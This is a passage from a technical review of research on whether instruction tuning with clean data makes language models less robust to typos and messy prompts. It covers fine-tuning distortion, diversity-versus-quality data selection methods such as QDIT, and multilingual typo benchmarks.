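If the right answer y doesn't depend on e, the model does best by ignoring e. For the travel company, x would be the change the customer wants and e the way the customer types it. A cut-off destination changes the right answer, so it doesn't belong in e.

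Tobin and colleagues also removed their randomizations one at a time. Leaving distracting objects out of training raised the error on cluttered tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, and performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Removing the random noise added to the images made almost no difference. Variety in the scene prepared the network for the real world, so the result supports diverse data as much as messy data. Applied to agents, the same approach would mean training on tools that fail in many ways.

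### How tidy training could wear tolerance away

Everything so far concerns the weak claim. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism for the strong claim. The paper divides a model into pretrained features, which turn the input into a useful summary, and a "head", which turns the summary into an answer. A developer can train only the head or fine-tune both parts.

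Fine-tuning on only tidy examples can make a model respond wrongly to messy text, even if every example is correct. In a small example, the input has two parts, x₁, found in all text, and x₂, found only in messy text. The right answer is 2(x₁ + x₂), and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The training examples are all tidy, so x₂ is zero in each of them. Training the head alone, from a starting weight of zero, gives it a weight of 2, which is right for messy text too. Fine-tuning everything from the same start, in small steps, also changes the feature's weight on x₁. Training stops when that weight is about 1.6 and the head weight is about 1.25, because their product is 2. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1, since x₂ is always zero in training. The model therefore answers tidy inputs perfectly but multiplies x₂ by about 1.25 instead of 2, which is over a third too low.

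Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than training the head alone on images like those in training (85.1 percent against 82.9), but less accurate on average across ten unfamiliar test sets (59.3 percent against 66.2). Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets built to resemble the training images closely. This result can't settle whether a misspelt request is similarly close to a tidy one or much further from it.

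The result may also apply less to language models, because the damage depends on starting with an untrained head. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole model, accuracy on the unfamiliar sets rose to 68.9 percent, the best of the three methods. Instruction tuning normally starts from the output layer that pretraining produced, so a language model begins closer to that safer case.

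Later work on language models suggests that forgetting during fine-tuning depends more on the training responses than on the prompts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised training erased more of its earlier ability than reinforcement learning did for the same gain on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base and tuned models on the new task, a measure of how much their probabilities for possible answers differ. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning mainly to its use of the model's own outputs. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simple classifier, that even correct demonstrations cause forgetting when training also fits their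 style. If tuning reduces tolerance of typos in the same way, adding typos to the prompts may help little while the responses still train the model towards an unfamiliar style. However, none of the benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used has misspelt prompts, so tuning may not erase tolerance of typos.

### Have large models read enough typos already?

The translation systems that broke so easily were small, and their training text was narrow. A large base model has already read billions of typos, so adding a few thousand more in post-training might seem pointless. Results from Peters and Martins partly support this objection. They swapped letters in English sentences for translation into French and fitted a line to each system's decline in COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. According to these lines, with a swap in every word, a conventional system would lose 71 points,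 the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter TowerInstruct 19 points, and GPT-3.5 only 4. All three scored within about a point of each other on clean text. An estimated 2.2 percent of words in English Reddit posts are misspelled, and at that rate the losses would be roughly 1.6, 0.4 and 0.1 points.

None of the open models Peters and Martins tested had any training designed for robustness. They leave open why some were more robust than others, and the results don't prove that reading typos was the cause. NLLB, a system trained on translated sentence pairs in 202 languages, lost about as much quality as TowerInstruct, although it isn't a general language model. Another multilingual system, about the same size as a smaller NLLB model, did nearly as badly as the conventional system.

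Specific components account for some of a model's tolerance for typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies components that respond to typos, including one in Gemma 2 that repairs a word using related words around it. Disabling the "typo neurons" also lowered accuracy on clean text, so they evidently help process ordinary text too. That is some reason to expect training on clean data to preserve them, which makes it a little less likely that models need to see messy inputs in training.

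Models that have already seen messy inputs can still become more robust. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports an average relative drop in performance of 78.2 percent before fine-tuning, 12.8 percent after fine-tuning on unaltered data and 8.2 percent after fine-tuning on perturbed data. These results support the weak claim that perturbed data helps, but not the strong claim that models need it, since fine-tuning on unaltered data achieved most of the reduction.

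### Learning only the artificial pattern

The other serious objection is that a model trained on artificial noise may learn to handle only that noise. The starkest example comes from image classifiers. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted pictures, and each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. Yet a network trained on black and white specks was close to guessing on pictures with uniform grain, which looks much the same to a person. Even networks trained on eight other image conditions scored only 11 to 14 percent on whichever of the two noises had been left out. Guessing would score 6 percent, and networks trained on that noise scored over 70 percent.

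In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether 204 image models did better on new photographs than their accuracy on the standard test would predict. Robustness to artificial distortions often carried over to these photographs only a little or not at all. Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped with several kinds of natural change, and not always.

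Domain randomization worked with unrealistic pictures, so artificial variation can help. It has to cover the changes that matter, as the deletions did for German misspellings, and nobody has established how much variety is enough for text. More lifelike noise may help, such as typos based on keyboard layouts, which people judged more natural than purely random ones in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026), two small models trained on a mixture of clean and damaged tables improved on both, by 4.8 and 8.7 percent on the damaged ones. The paper takes this as a sign that the models learned to reason robustly instead of memorizing the distortions, but the test tables had the same kinds of damage as the training tables. Telling those explanations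 apart requires training on some kinds of error and testing on others, preferably errors that real users made.

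## The case for diversity, and how it trades against quality

A filter that throws out "can u move my fligt to tusday" because of its typos may also remove one of the few training examples in which somebody wants to change a booking. According to the third view, the harm comes from losing the booking example, rather than the typos. On this view, a model copes with a new request if its training set contained a similar one, so developers should care about coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible requests the set represents. Text with typos then helps only if it covers requests that the rest of the set doesn't, and cleaning hurts only if it leaves such requests uncovered.

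Some of the evidence for small, clean training sets also fits the case for diversity, since LIMA's prompts were varied and AlpaGasus's filter removed programming examples. A proper test needs a measure of coverage and a way to increase coverage with a known loss of quality.

### How QDIT picks examples

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, supplied both with a method called Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning, or QDIT. It picks a small subset A from a large dataset V. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector called an embedding, gives every prompt a position in space. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The diversity of the subset is

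d(A) = Σ over all v in V of [ max over a in A of sim(a, v) ]

The facility-location function adds up the similarity between each example in the full dataset and the selected example most similar to it. Its name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby.

Each example a also has a quality score q(a), which comes from ChatGPT or from a reward model. Given the examples already selected, QDIT scores a candidate as

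f(a | A) = (1 − α) · d(a | A) + α · q(a)

where d(a | A) is the amount by which adding a would raise d, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The algorithm is greedy. It scores every remaining candidate, adds the one with the highest score to A, scores the rest again, and stops when A is large enough. With α = 1 it ranks examples by quality alone, as AlpaGasus does. With α = 0 it considers only coverage.

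Suppose V contains four tidy prompts and two messy ones. Each prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.9 with the others in its group and 0.2 with those in the other group. Tidy prompts have a quality score of 0.9 and messy ones 0.4. A tidy prompt goes in first, because it raises d from zero to 1 + 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 4.1, while a messy one would raise it only to 2.7. For the next pick:

- Another tidy prompt raises its own best similarity from 0.9 to 1 and changes nothing else, so it adds 0.1 to d.
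- A messy prompt raises its own best similarity from 0.2 to 1 and its neighbour's from 0.2 to 0.9, so it adds 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

The tidy candidate therefore scores 0.1(1 − α) + 0.9α and the messy one 1.5(1 − α) + 0.4α. The scores are equal when 1.4(1 − α) = 0.5α, or α ≈ 0.74. Below that value, QDIT picks the messy prompt despite its low quality score, and above it, a second tidy one. Bukharin and colleagues used α = 0.7 for four of their datasets and 0.9 for the fifth. Comparing those settings with 0.74 means little, because d is a sum that grows with the size of the dataset and reward models use other scales.

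The example also shows how much QDIT depends on the pool it starts from. Facility location scores a subset by how well it represents that pool, so a messy prompt with no neighbour would add only 0.8, whereas one of a hundred similar messy prompts would add 0.8 + 99 × 0.7 = 70.1. If an earlier filter has removed most of the messy prompts, keeping the rest adds little to QDIT's diversity score.

### What QDIT achieved in 2023

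Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1 7B, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They selected 10,000 examples from each of three large datasets, 3,000 from Alpaca and 1,000 from Dolly, and compared QDIT with random selection and selection on quality alone. Claude 2 judged the resulting models against one trained on all of Alpaca. The win score is 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons, so a score of 1 means a model won as often as it lost.

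Selecting on quality alone raised the average win score by 6.4 percent over random selection. The more interesting results concern the tenth of test prompts on which each model did worst:

| Dataset | Random | Quality only | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixed (Alpaca, Dolly and a third set) | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Alpaca | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
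| Dolly | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

On these hard prompts, quality-only selection did worse than random selection on two of the five datasets, although the difference on LMSYS-Chat is too small to be meaningful. QDIT outperformed quality-only selection by 6.3 percent on average, and by 5.2 percent when a reward model did the scoring. However, it did worse than quality-only selection on the mixed set and worse than random selection on Alpaca. On standard benchmarks, QDIT also had a higher average than quality-only selection on four of the five datasets, but random selection scored highest on Alpaca, at 52.2, compared with 51.4 for QDIT and 49.6 for quality-only selection.

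The reward scores call for some caution because, on every dataset except Alpaca, the quality scores came from a reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, and apparently the same model then scored the results. Training on examples chosen for high reward tends to produce a model that earns high reward, which favors both QDIT and quality-only selection over random selection. It shouldn't favor QDIT over quality-only selection, since QDIT gives the reward less weight. Claude 2's judgments are more independent, though the reward model's scores still determined which prompts counted as the worst tenth.

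*Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* measures robustness as worst-case performance, where the worst cases are hard prompts rather than corrupted ones. Its tests don't add typos to prompts or cut them short. Some prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' conversations, and may already have been untidy, but the results don't separate them. QDIT's gains therefore don't directly measure the robustness gap.

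Bukharin and colleagues illustrate how coverage might help. One test prompt asked for ideas for a short video. The closest prompt in QDIT's training set asked how to make a short video about nutrition, while the closest in the quality-only set had nothing to do with videos. The QDIT model made useful suggestions, and the other model only repeated the requirements. In general, QDIT's subsets contained the nearest match to a test prompt more often than the quality-only subsets did. Bukharin and colleagues add that it is hard to attribute the better answers directly to these closer matches.

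### Many tasks, few examples of each

Toy tasks give cleaner evidence that task diversity matters, because experimenters can control the diversity exactly. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained models to rewrite strings of letters. Each training example applied one instruction, such as replacing "ab" with "c", to one string. The researchers varied the number of different instructions and the number of examples of each. Once the training set had enough different instructions, models began to follow ones they had never seen, even with very few examples per instruction.

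In similar experiments, *Only-IF* (2024) found that models trained on more than about 1,000 distinct instructions handled new ones well. When the data also included strings to which the rule didn't apply, about 400 were enough. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) extended the result to a practical task and found that instructions unrelated to code improved a model's programming. It also found that the instructions needed to differ in meaning, however many there were.

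The strings in these experiments contain no noise, so a model can learn to generalize to new tasks from clean data, provided there are enough tasks. That counts against the idea that every kind of generalization requires noisy data. The experiments didn't test whether the result carries over to noise, such as whether the same model would understand a misspelt instruction. If it did, it would favour training on a few examples each of many kinds of error, as Belinkov and Bisk's translation results also suggest.

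### Comparisons on newer models

Researchers have since compared selection methods on larger pools of data. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) examined whether difficult or representative examples make better training data. *H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) and *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) each proposed a new diversity method and tested QDIT alongside it. Other papers used the language model itself to choose its training data, among them *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*. The scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

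| Study | Model | Examples selected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandia and colleagues | OLMo 2, 7B | 2,500 of 50,000 | Knowledge exam (MMLU): coverage 62.6, random 61.2, full set 62.2 |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | 50,000 of 939,000 | Overall average: H-MSAE 61.6, QDIT 60.4, random 57.3, full set 56.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Two base models | 10,000, from three pools | Selection by answer divergence beat strong rivals on six benchmarks |
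| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | LongCat, 560B | 210,000 from a large corpus | Beat the full corpus on several reasoning benchmarks |
| Ivison and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | 326,000 of 5.8 million | Average of seven tests: matched to tasks 50.9, human-designed mix 49.5, balanced random 47.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | 10,000 from three combined sets | Combined chat score: NovelSelect 1.55, QDIT 1.25, random 1.20 |

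### Why random selection is hard to beat

Elaborate selection methods often lose to picking examples at random. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reran several methods that need no outside model to score the data, on two datasets with millions of examples. Nearly all of them struggled to beat random selection by a significant margin, and the comparisons suggested that diversity mattered more than high quality. Similarly, when Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples for several tasks at once, only two methods, both of which compare embeddings, beat a random sample balanced across data sources. Some methods got worse when given a larger pool. The average score for a method that selects difficult examples fell from 38.7 to 35.8 when the pool grew from 200,000 to 5.8 million examples, although it still picked 10,000. This is presumably because a larger pool contains more extreme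 examples, which a method that ranks by difficulty selects first.

A random sample, by contrast, represents its pool automatically. To measure this, Pandia and colleagues sorted all the examples into clusters by their embeddings. They then compared each cluster's share of the full dataset, P, with its share of the selected subset, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

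KL divergence, which also predicted forgetting in the work on reinforcement learning, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is zero when every cluster makes up the same share of both sets. Random selection always had the lowest divergence. On three question-answering datasets and two models, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so models trained on less representative subsets tended to be less accurate.

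Pandia and colleagues say they haven't shown causation. The correlation pools subsets ranging from 1 to 75 percent of the data, and size alone would produce some of the correlation, because a larger subset resembles the whole more closely and also tends to train a better model.

Their direct test is more informative. To select a given number of examples, they divided the data into that many clusters and took one example at random from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random selection, as one would expect if random selection already covers a narrow dataset well. On a 50,000-example sample of the much more varied Tulu 3 data, clustering did better than random selection on MMLU. On programming problems, random selection led 36.5 to 31.8 with 5 percent of the data, but clustering led 40.2 to 37.5 with 25 percent. Training on the whole sample gave 45.9,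 so no subset had enough code.

These results are good evidence that coverage matters more than difficulty. They don't show whether coverage also matters more than quality, because the experiment included no filter based on a judge's quality scores.

### Does diversity have to cost quality?

Bukharin and colleagues describe an inherent trade-off between diversity and quality, and it appears in QDIT as α varies. But the trade-off can be small. Cui and colleagues measured five selections from the Tulu 3 data, and the one made with their own method had both the highest average quality score and the widest spread of embeddings. A developer choosing 50,000 examples out of 939,000 can find some good ones in most regions of the embedding space. The trade-off matters more when a whole region scores badly, as could happen if a judge marked down misspelt prompts.

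The H-MSAE method breaks each conversation's embedding into a small number of active "concepts", some broad and some narrow. For each concept, it adds up how strongly the selected examples express it, giving a total t, and scores that total as (t + ε)^γ − ε^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and ε is a small constant. If γ is 0.5 and ε is negligible, the first unit of a concept adds 1 to the score and the fourth adds only √4 − √3 ≈ 0.27. The method multiplies each example's contribution by its quality, so a very good example that covers nothing new would gain little, whereas QDIT can select such an example because it adds quality as a separate term.

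Cui and colleagues added the quality weights because they worried that "rare or noisy examples can receive high coverage gains", which is how a messy prompt gets into the subset in the QDIT example. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the quality weights lowered the average score from 46.8 to 45.4, so quality matters as well as coverage, at least on clean tests. QDIT, which also uses both coverage and quality, beat random selection on all three model sizes by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

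They also give a mathematical argument for wanting both. Each training example has a gradient, and training moves the model's weights against it. For a subset with average gradient ḡ, one step of size η reduces the loss on the target task by approximately

U ≈ η g·ḡ − ½ η² ḡᵀHḡ

where g is the gradient of the target loss and H describes its curvature. The first term is the progress made in the right direction. The second is the cost of overshooting. Now suppose that every example contributes equally to the first term and is equally strong. If the examples also push in different directions, the pushes that don't help partly cancel, ḡ gets shorter and the model overshoots less. Random noise in the gradients does the opposite. The theorem therefore splits the expected benefit into a constant, a part that rises with average quality and a part that rises with diversity.

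"Quality" in this theorem means low random noise. Noise that is independent across examples averages out as the subset grows, so this kind of quality should matter less in a large dataset. A systematic fault, such as answers that always guess what a cut-off request left out, remains however large the subset is. Cui and colleagues also note that diverse embeddings are not guaranteed to produce diverse gradients.

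Developers may be trading diversity against the wrong measure of quality. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted examples by several simple measures and trained separate models on the low, middle and high scorers. Response ratio, the share of an example taken up by the answer, predicted the value of the training data better than commonly used alternatives. A short, misspelt request with a full answer would have a high response ratio.

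### Different measures of diversity disagree

Facility location is one of many ways to measure diversity, and it isn't reliable. Yang and colleagues built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples, trained Llama 3 8B on each, and checked how well 11 existing measures predicted the scores GPT-4 gave the models' answers. Facility location had a correlation of 0.77 with those scores, but only 0.08 in a smaller experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B. For both models, QDIT's subsets and random ones had the same facility-location value to three digits. The random subsets evidently covered the pool about as well as facility location can measure, yet the models trained on QDIT's subsets were still somewhat better.

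The measure that Yang and colleagues propose, NovelSum, adds up the novelty of each example xᵢ:

v(xᵢ) = Σ over j of [ (1 / rank of xⱼ) · √(density at xⱼ) · distance(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

The nearest neighbour has rank 1 and counts most, so an example gets little credit for differing from examples that are very unlike it. The density factor increases distances in crowded regions such as mathematics, where a model can learn different things from two problems that look alike. NovelSum's correlation with the scores was 0.97 on Llama and 0.90 on Qwen. Those figures probably overstate its value for choosing between sensible datasets, because some of the training sets consisted mostly of duplicates, which should rate poorly on any decent measure.

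A simple measure of vocabulary variety had a weak negative correlation with performance, around −0.3. This is only weak evidence against misspellings, which raise vocabulary counts because every misspelt form counts as a new word. The tests were ordinary chat prompts, and the pool was less messy than the raw data. Yang and colleagues had first removed every example shorter than 256 tokens, because short examples were often poor and tended to be outliers in the embedding space. That filter would have removed the flight request and a brief confirmation before anyone measured diversity.

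### Coverage of what?

A subset can represent its pool perfectly and still lack what users ask for, if the pool lacks it. Ivison and colleagues therefore selected data by its similarity to sample queries from the intended tasks. Their method, RDS+, measures this similarity using the internal activations of the model to be trained. It picks the closest match for each query in turn, so no single task can fill the subset. RDS+ had the best average score in every setting they tried, but its queries came from the same benchmarks as the tests, which gave it an advantage over random selection.

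Without that advantage the results were uneven. With queries from Arena Hard, a set of demanding chat prompts, the average for Llama 2 fell only from 50.9 to 50.4. With the newer Llama 3.1 8B and the Tulu 3 pool, Arena Hard queries gave 67.3, well below the 74.7 of a balanced random sample. Queries from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, gave Llama 2 an average of 47.8, barely better than random. All seven tests were standard benchmarks, however. A model trained on data that resembles WildChat might well do better with the people who use WildChat, but the experiment didn't test this.

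A developer can also match data to what the model has not yet learned. Li and colleagues had the model answer each prompt several times with high randomness, and kept the prompts whose answers spread widely and in several directions in the embedding space. Such methods tend to select harder data rather than more diverse data, a known weakness that *MADS* (2026) describes. Taken to an extreme, this can badly hurt performance. When Pandia and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on the 1 percent of their Tulu 3 sample that the model predicted least well, the model scored 11.5 on a set of reasoning problems, against 47.4 after training on a random 1 percent.

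The LongCat developers selected examples for both difficulty and coverage, on a far larger model than the others. They started with K-Center-Greedy, an algorithm that repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything selected so far. They multiplied that distance by a measure of perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. Averaging perplexity over a long solution can hide one difficult step, so they used the highest average over any stretch of 512 tokens. If seven stretches of a solution have a perplexity of 3 and the eighth has 20, the overall average is about 5, but their measure is 20.

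The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* found that training on 210,000 selected general-reasoning examples produced a better model than training on the full corpus. It doesn't give the size of the corpus or of the improvement, and it doesn't compare the subset with a random one of the same size. Since random subsets can also match or beat a full dataset, the result shows that a developer can discard much of a reasoning corpus without loss, but not how much the selection method contributed.

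Unlike QDIT, K-Center-Greedy ignores how many neighbours a prompt has and selects by distance alone. In the six-prompt example, it would pick a messy prompt second even if there were only one. Multiplying by perplexity would probably strengthen this effect, because misspelt text is harder to predict. Whether messy prompts survive selection can therefore depend on the algorithm, even when nobody considered such prompts in choosing it.

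### Task diversity without surface diversity

All of this assumes that the sentence encoder places messy prompts far from tidy ones. But most encoders learn to place texts with the same meaning close together, and a misspelt request means the same as its tidy version. The similarity of 0.2 between groups in the QDIT example would be more reasonable for prompts about different subjects. If the similarity is c instead, the messy prompt adds 1.9 − 2c to d, and with α = 0.7, QDIT picks it only if c is below about 0.32. At c = 0.9 it adds 0.1, the same as another tidy prompt, so QDIT picks the tidy prompt for its higher quality score at every α above zero.

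Measured similarities between clean and misspelt sentences are often well above 0.32. *NLP Verification* (2024) altered sentences and counted how many kept a similarity above 0.6 with the original. Character errors reduced similarity less than rewording by a language model did. With a small encoder, 88 percent of the misspelt sentences stayed above 0.6, compared with 67 percent of the reworded ones. With a larger encoder, the figures were 98 and 79 percent.

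Methods with a similarity cut-off could discard such prompts, as semantic deduplication can. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), for example, skips any candidate too similar to an example already in the set. Bukharin and colleagues tested a variant of QDIT that takes examples in order of quality and rejects any whose similarity to a selected one exceeds 0.5. If the judge rates the tidy version of a prompt above the misspelt one, the cut-off excludes the misspelt one, and the dataset keeps its task diversity but loses surface diversity.

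Other encoders do separate messy text from tidy text. *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2024) found that LASER, a widely used multilingual encoder, often failed to place social media posts near their corrected versions. Keyboard typos and abbreviations were among the hardest cases. In *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), most changes to whole words left a sentence's embedding close to the original, while many changes to single characters moved it far away. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) attributes such differences to tokenization. Encoders respond to a dropped word in nearly the same way, but they split a misspelt word differently.

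A spelling-sensitive encoder doesn't solve the problem, however. *Focus On Facts* (2026) points out that semantic similarity models store style and content in the same representation. A misspelt question about flights might therefore sit near a misspelt question about cooking, and a selector could treat one as covering both. Nishimwe and colleagues successfully retrained LASER to bring messy sentences closer to their tidy versions. That helps with search or translation, but in selecting training data it would make the loss of surface diversity more likely.

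Several recent methods embed the answer along with the prompt. Cui and colleagues encode the whole conversation, and Pandia and colleagues take the model's internal state at the last token of the example, after the response. Ten misspelt words at the start of a long exchange probably have little effect on either embedding.

One remedy would be to measure the two kinds of diversity separately. *StyleDistance* (2024) trains encoders that place texts close together if they share a writing style, whatever their subject. *STEB* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing such style encoders with ordinary ones, including the one QDIT uses. A developer could compute facility location twice, once with each type of embedding, and add the results. In the six-prompt example, a messy prompt with a similarity of 0.9 to the tidy ones in meaning but 0.2 in style would again add about 1.5 to the total. The messy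 prompt would still have to be in the pool and have a good answer attached.

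## Are instruction-tuned models more easily upset by bad input than base models?

If the strong claim is right, a model tuned on clean data should cope worse with bad input than its base model. Several teams have compared base models with their tuned versions, but their results conflict, partly because they measured different things. Typos often lower a tuned model's score at least as much as its base model's, but none of the comparisons shows that clean data is the reason.

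### Keyboard typos in twelve languages

The broadest test uses MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors. Raoyuan Zhao, Yihong Liu and colleagues built it for *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. The user sets a typo rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. It then adds them one at a time:

1. It picks a word with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely as a 4-letter one.
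2. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, and the last letter is twice as likely as the second.
3. It makes one of four errors: replacing the letter with a neighbour on the same row of that language's keyboard, inserting a neighbour, dropping the letter, or swapping it with the next one. Insertions make up 15 percent of errors and the other three 28 percent each.
4. It halves the word's chance of being picked again.

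The program swaps two letters only if they are typed with different hands. In "flight", it can swap the g and the h, but not the l and the i. It doesn't change numbers, because that could change the right answer.

At least 15 people per language each judged 30 sentences to check whether MulTypo's typos look human. Half the sentences had MulTypo errors, and half had the same four kinds of error placed without regard to the keyboard. English readers found 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. Readers also rated MulTypo significantly more natural in ten other languages. It did slightly worse only in Arabic, where the difference could be chance. The ratings are less reliable for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian because more than half the raters were not fluent speakers.

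The researchers then tested nine base models and the tuned version of each, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with typos in 10, 40 or 70 percent of words. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, two kinds of multiple-choice question, school mathematics and translation. Each prompt included three worked examples, which also had typos but kept their correct answers. The task instructions had no typos. Users ordinarily type the instructions themselves, so the test doesn't cover errors that typos there could cause.

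Among the tuned models, a typo rate of 10 percent caused relative score drops of 9.9, 5.7 and 3.7 percent for the small, medium and large Gemma models, 9.5, 7.9 and 4.3 percent for OLMo, and 5.7, 8.2 and 5.7 percent for Qwen. Zhao, Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust. However, the smallest and largest Gemma models lost nearly the same number of percentage points, about 2.4 and 2.3. The largest had a smaller relative drop because its score without typos was higher, at about 61 compared with 24.

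Scores fell most in mathematics, where typos in 40 percent of words lowered the tuned Gemma models' score from around 48 to 33, a relative drop of about 31 percent. Across the families, the tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base models. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between Llama and Alpaca, because tuned models start from higher scores and have more points to lose.

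The researchers write in the abstract that tuning "may increase brittleness under noise", but at the end of the section comparing base and tuned models, they conclude only that tuning does not improve robustness. The second conclusion is better supported. It is compatible with the weak claim, whereas the first would be evidence for the strong one. They also suggest that tuning concentrates on clean prompts and so leaves models underprepared for noisy ones. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they didn't train any models.

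More worked examples in the prompt raised the scores but left the gap almost unchanged. The kind of typo mattered a good deal. At a rate of 40 percent, the 4-billion-parameter tuned Gemma scored 42.7 on mathematics with MulTypo's errors, 36.2 with errors from Wikipedia's edit history and 26.0 with the errors that ignore the keyboard. MulTypo was the mildest of the three in 12 of 15 comparisons. Studies that scatter random letters through a text therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary typing errors hurt, though MulTypo may understate it. (The Wikipedia edits also include some changes of meaning, which makes them harsher than pure typos.)

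The table gives the relative drop at a typo rate of 10 percent for the eight languages with enough test data. A negative number is a gain.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
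| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao, Liu and colleagues find that models are most robust in English and other languages in the Latin script. That fits Gemma and OLMo better than Qwen, whose scores fell more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. The languages also didn't all have the same tests. Greek had no mathematics problems, which typos affect most, and Bengali lacked the sentence-comparison task, which they affect least. OLMo's score may have dropped little in Bengali only because it was already low, at 20.3, on clean text. Still, all three model families handled typos badly in Hindi, which had the same set of tasks as English, so the difference between languages is probably real. Gemma was also more robust when translating from English than into it, as one would expect if typos in less familiar languages are harder to read.

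The same pattern appeared on harder problems. On 60 competition mathematics questions from 2025 and 2026, the Qwen models generally got worse as the typo rate rose, most of all in Bengali and Russian. Each question is worth 1.7 points, so small differences mean little.

### Typos and the models of 2026

Typos still lower the scores of newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released that year and since superseded, on four tests of reading, common sense and mathematics. When one word in ten had a letter replaced by a neighbouring key, its average score fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent. With its reasoning setting on high, it fell further, from 90.5 to 75.8 percent. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 86.9 to 73.2 percent, and to 70.2 percent when adjacent letters were swapped instead. Adding "um" or "you know"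 made almost no difference.

These losses are much larger than those in the MulTypo experiments at the same typo rate. Mistyped numbers may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the failures on mathematics to numeric tokens. A mistyped digit changes the problem itself, so tolerance to noise would not help a model solve a problem about 48 apples when the prompt has 84. But the models also lost accuracy on common-sense questions, where few answers depend on a number. Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 89.2 to 72.5 percent on one such test.

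Other recent tests found smaller losses. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard typos in French lowered the accuracy of six models by between 0.89 and 4.02 points. Larger models in the same family lost less accuracy, but the quality of the probabilities they assigned to their answers didn't necessarily decline less. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Korean typos lowered the accuracy of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another 2026 model. Errors in the letters that make up a Korean syllable harmed both models more than missing spaces did.

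Typos still matter, but Zhu and colleagues tested only tuned models, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the base model behind GPT-5.4. We therefore can't tell from their results whether post-training made the problem worse.

### Measuring sensitivity without a right answer

Accuracy hides some of what a typo does. A model can give a different wrong answer to every version of a question and still show no gap. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that measures how much a model's probabilities move when the prompt changes but its intent does not. Take N versions of a prompt, x₁ to x_N, and let yⱼ be the model's response to xⱼ, with Lⱼ tokens. The index for that set is

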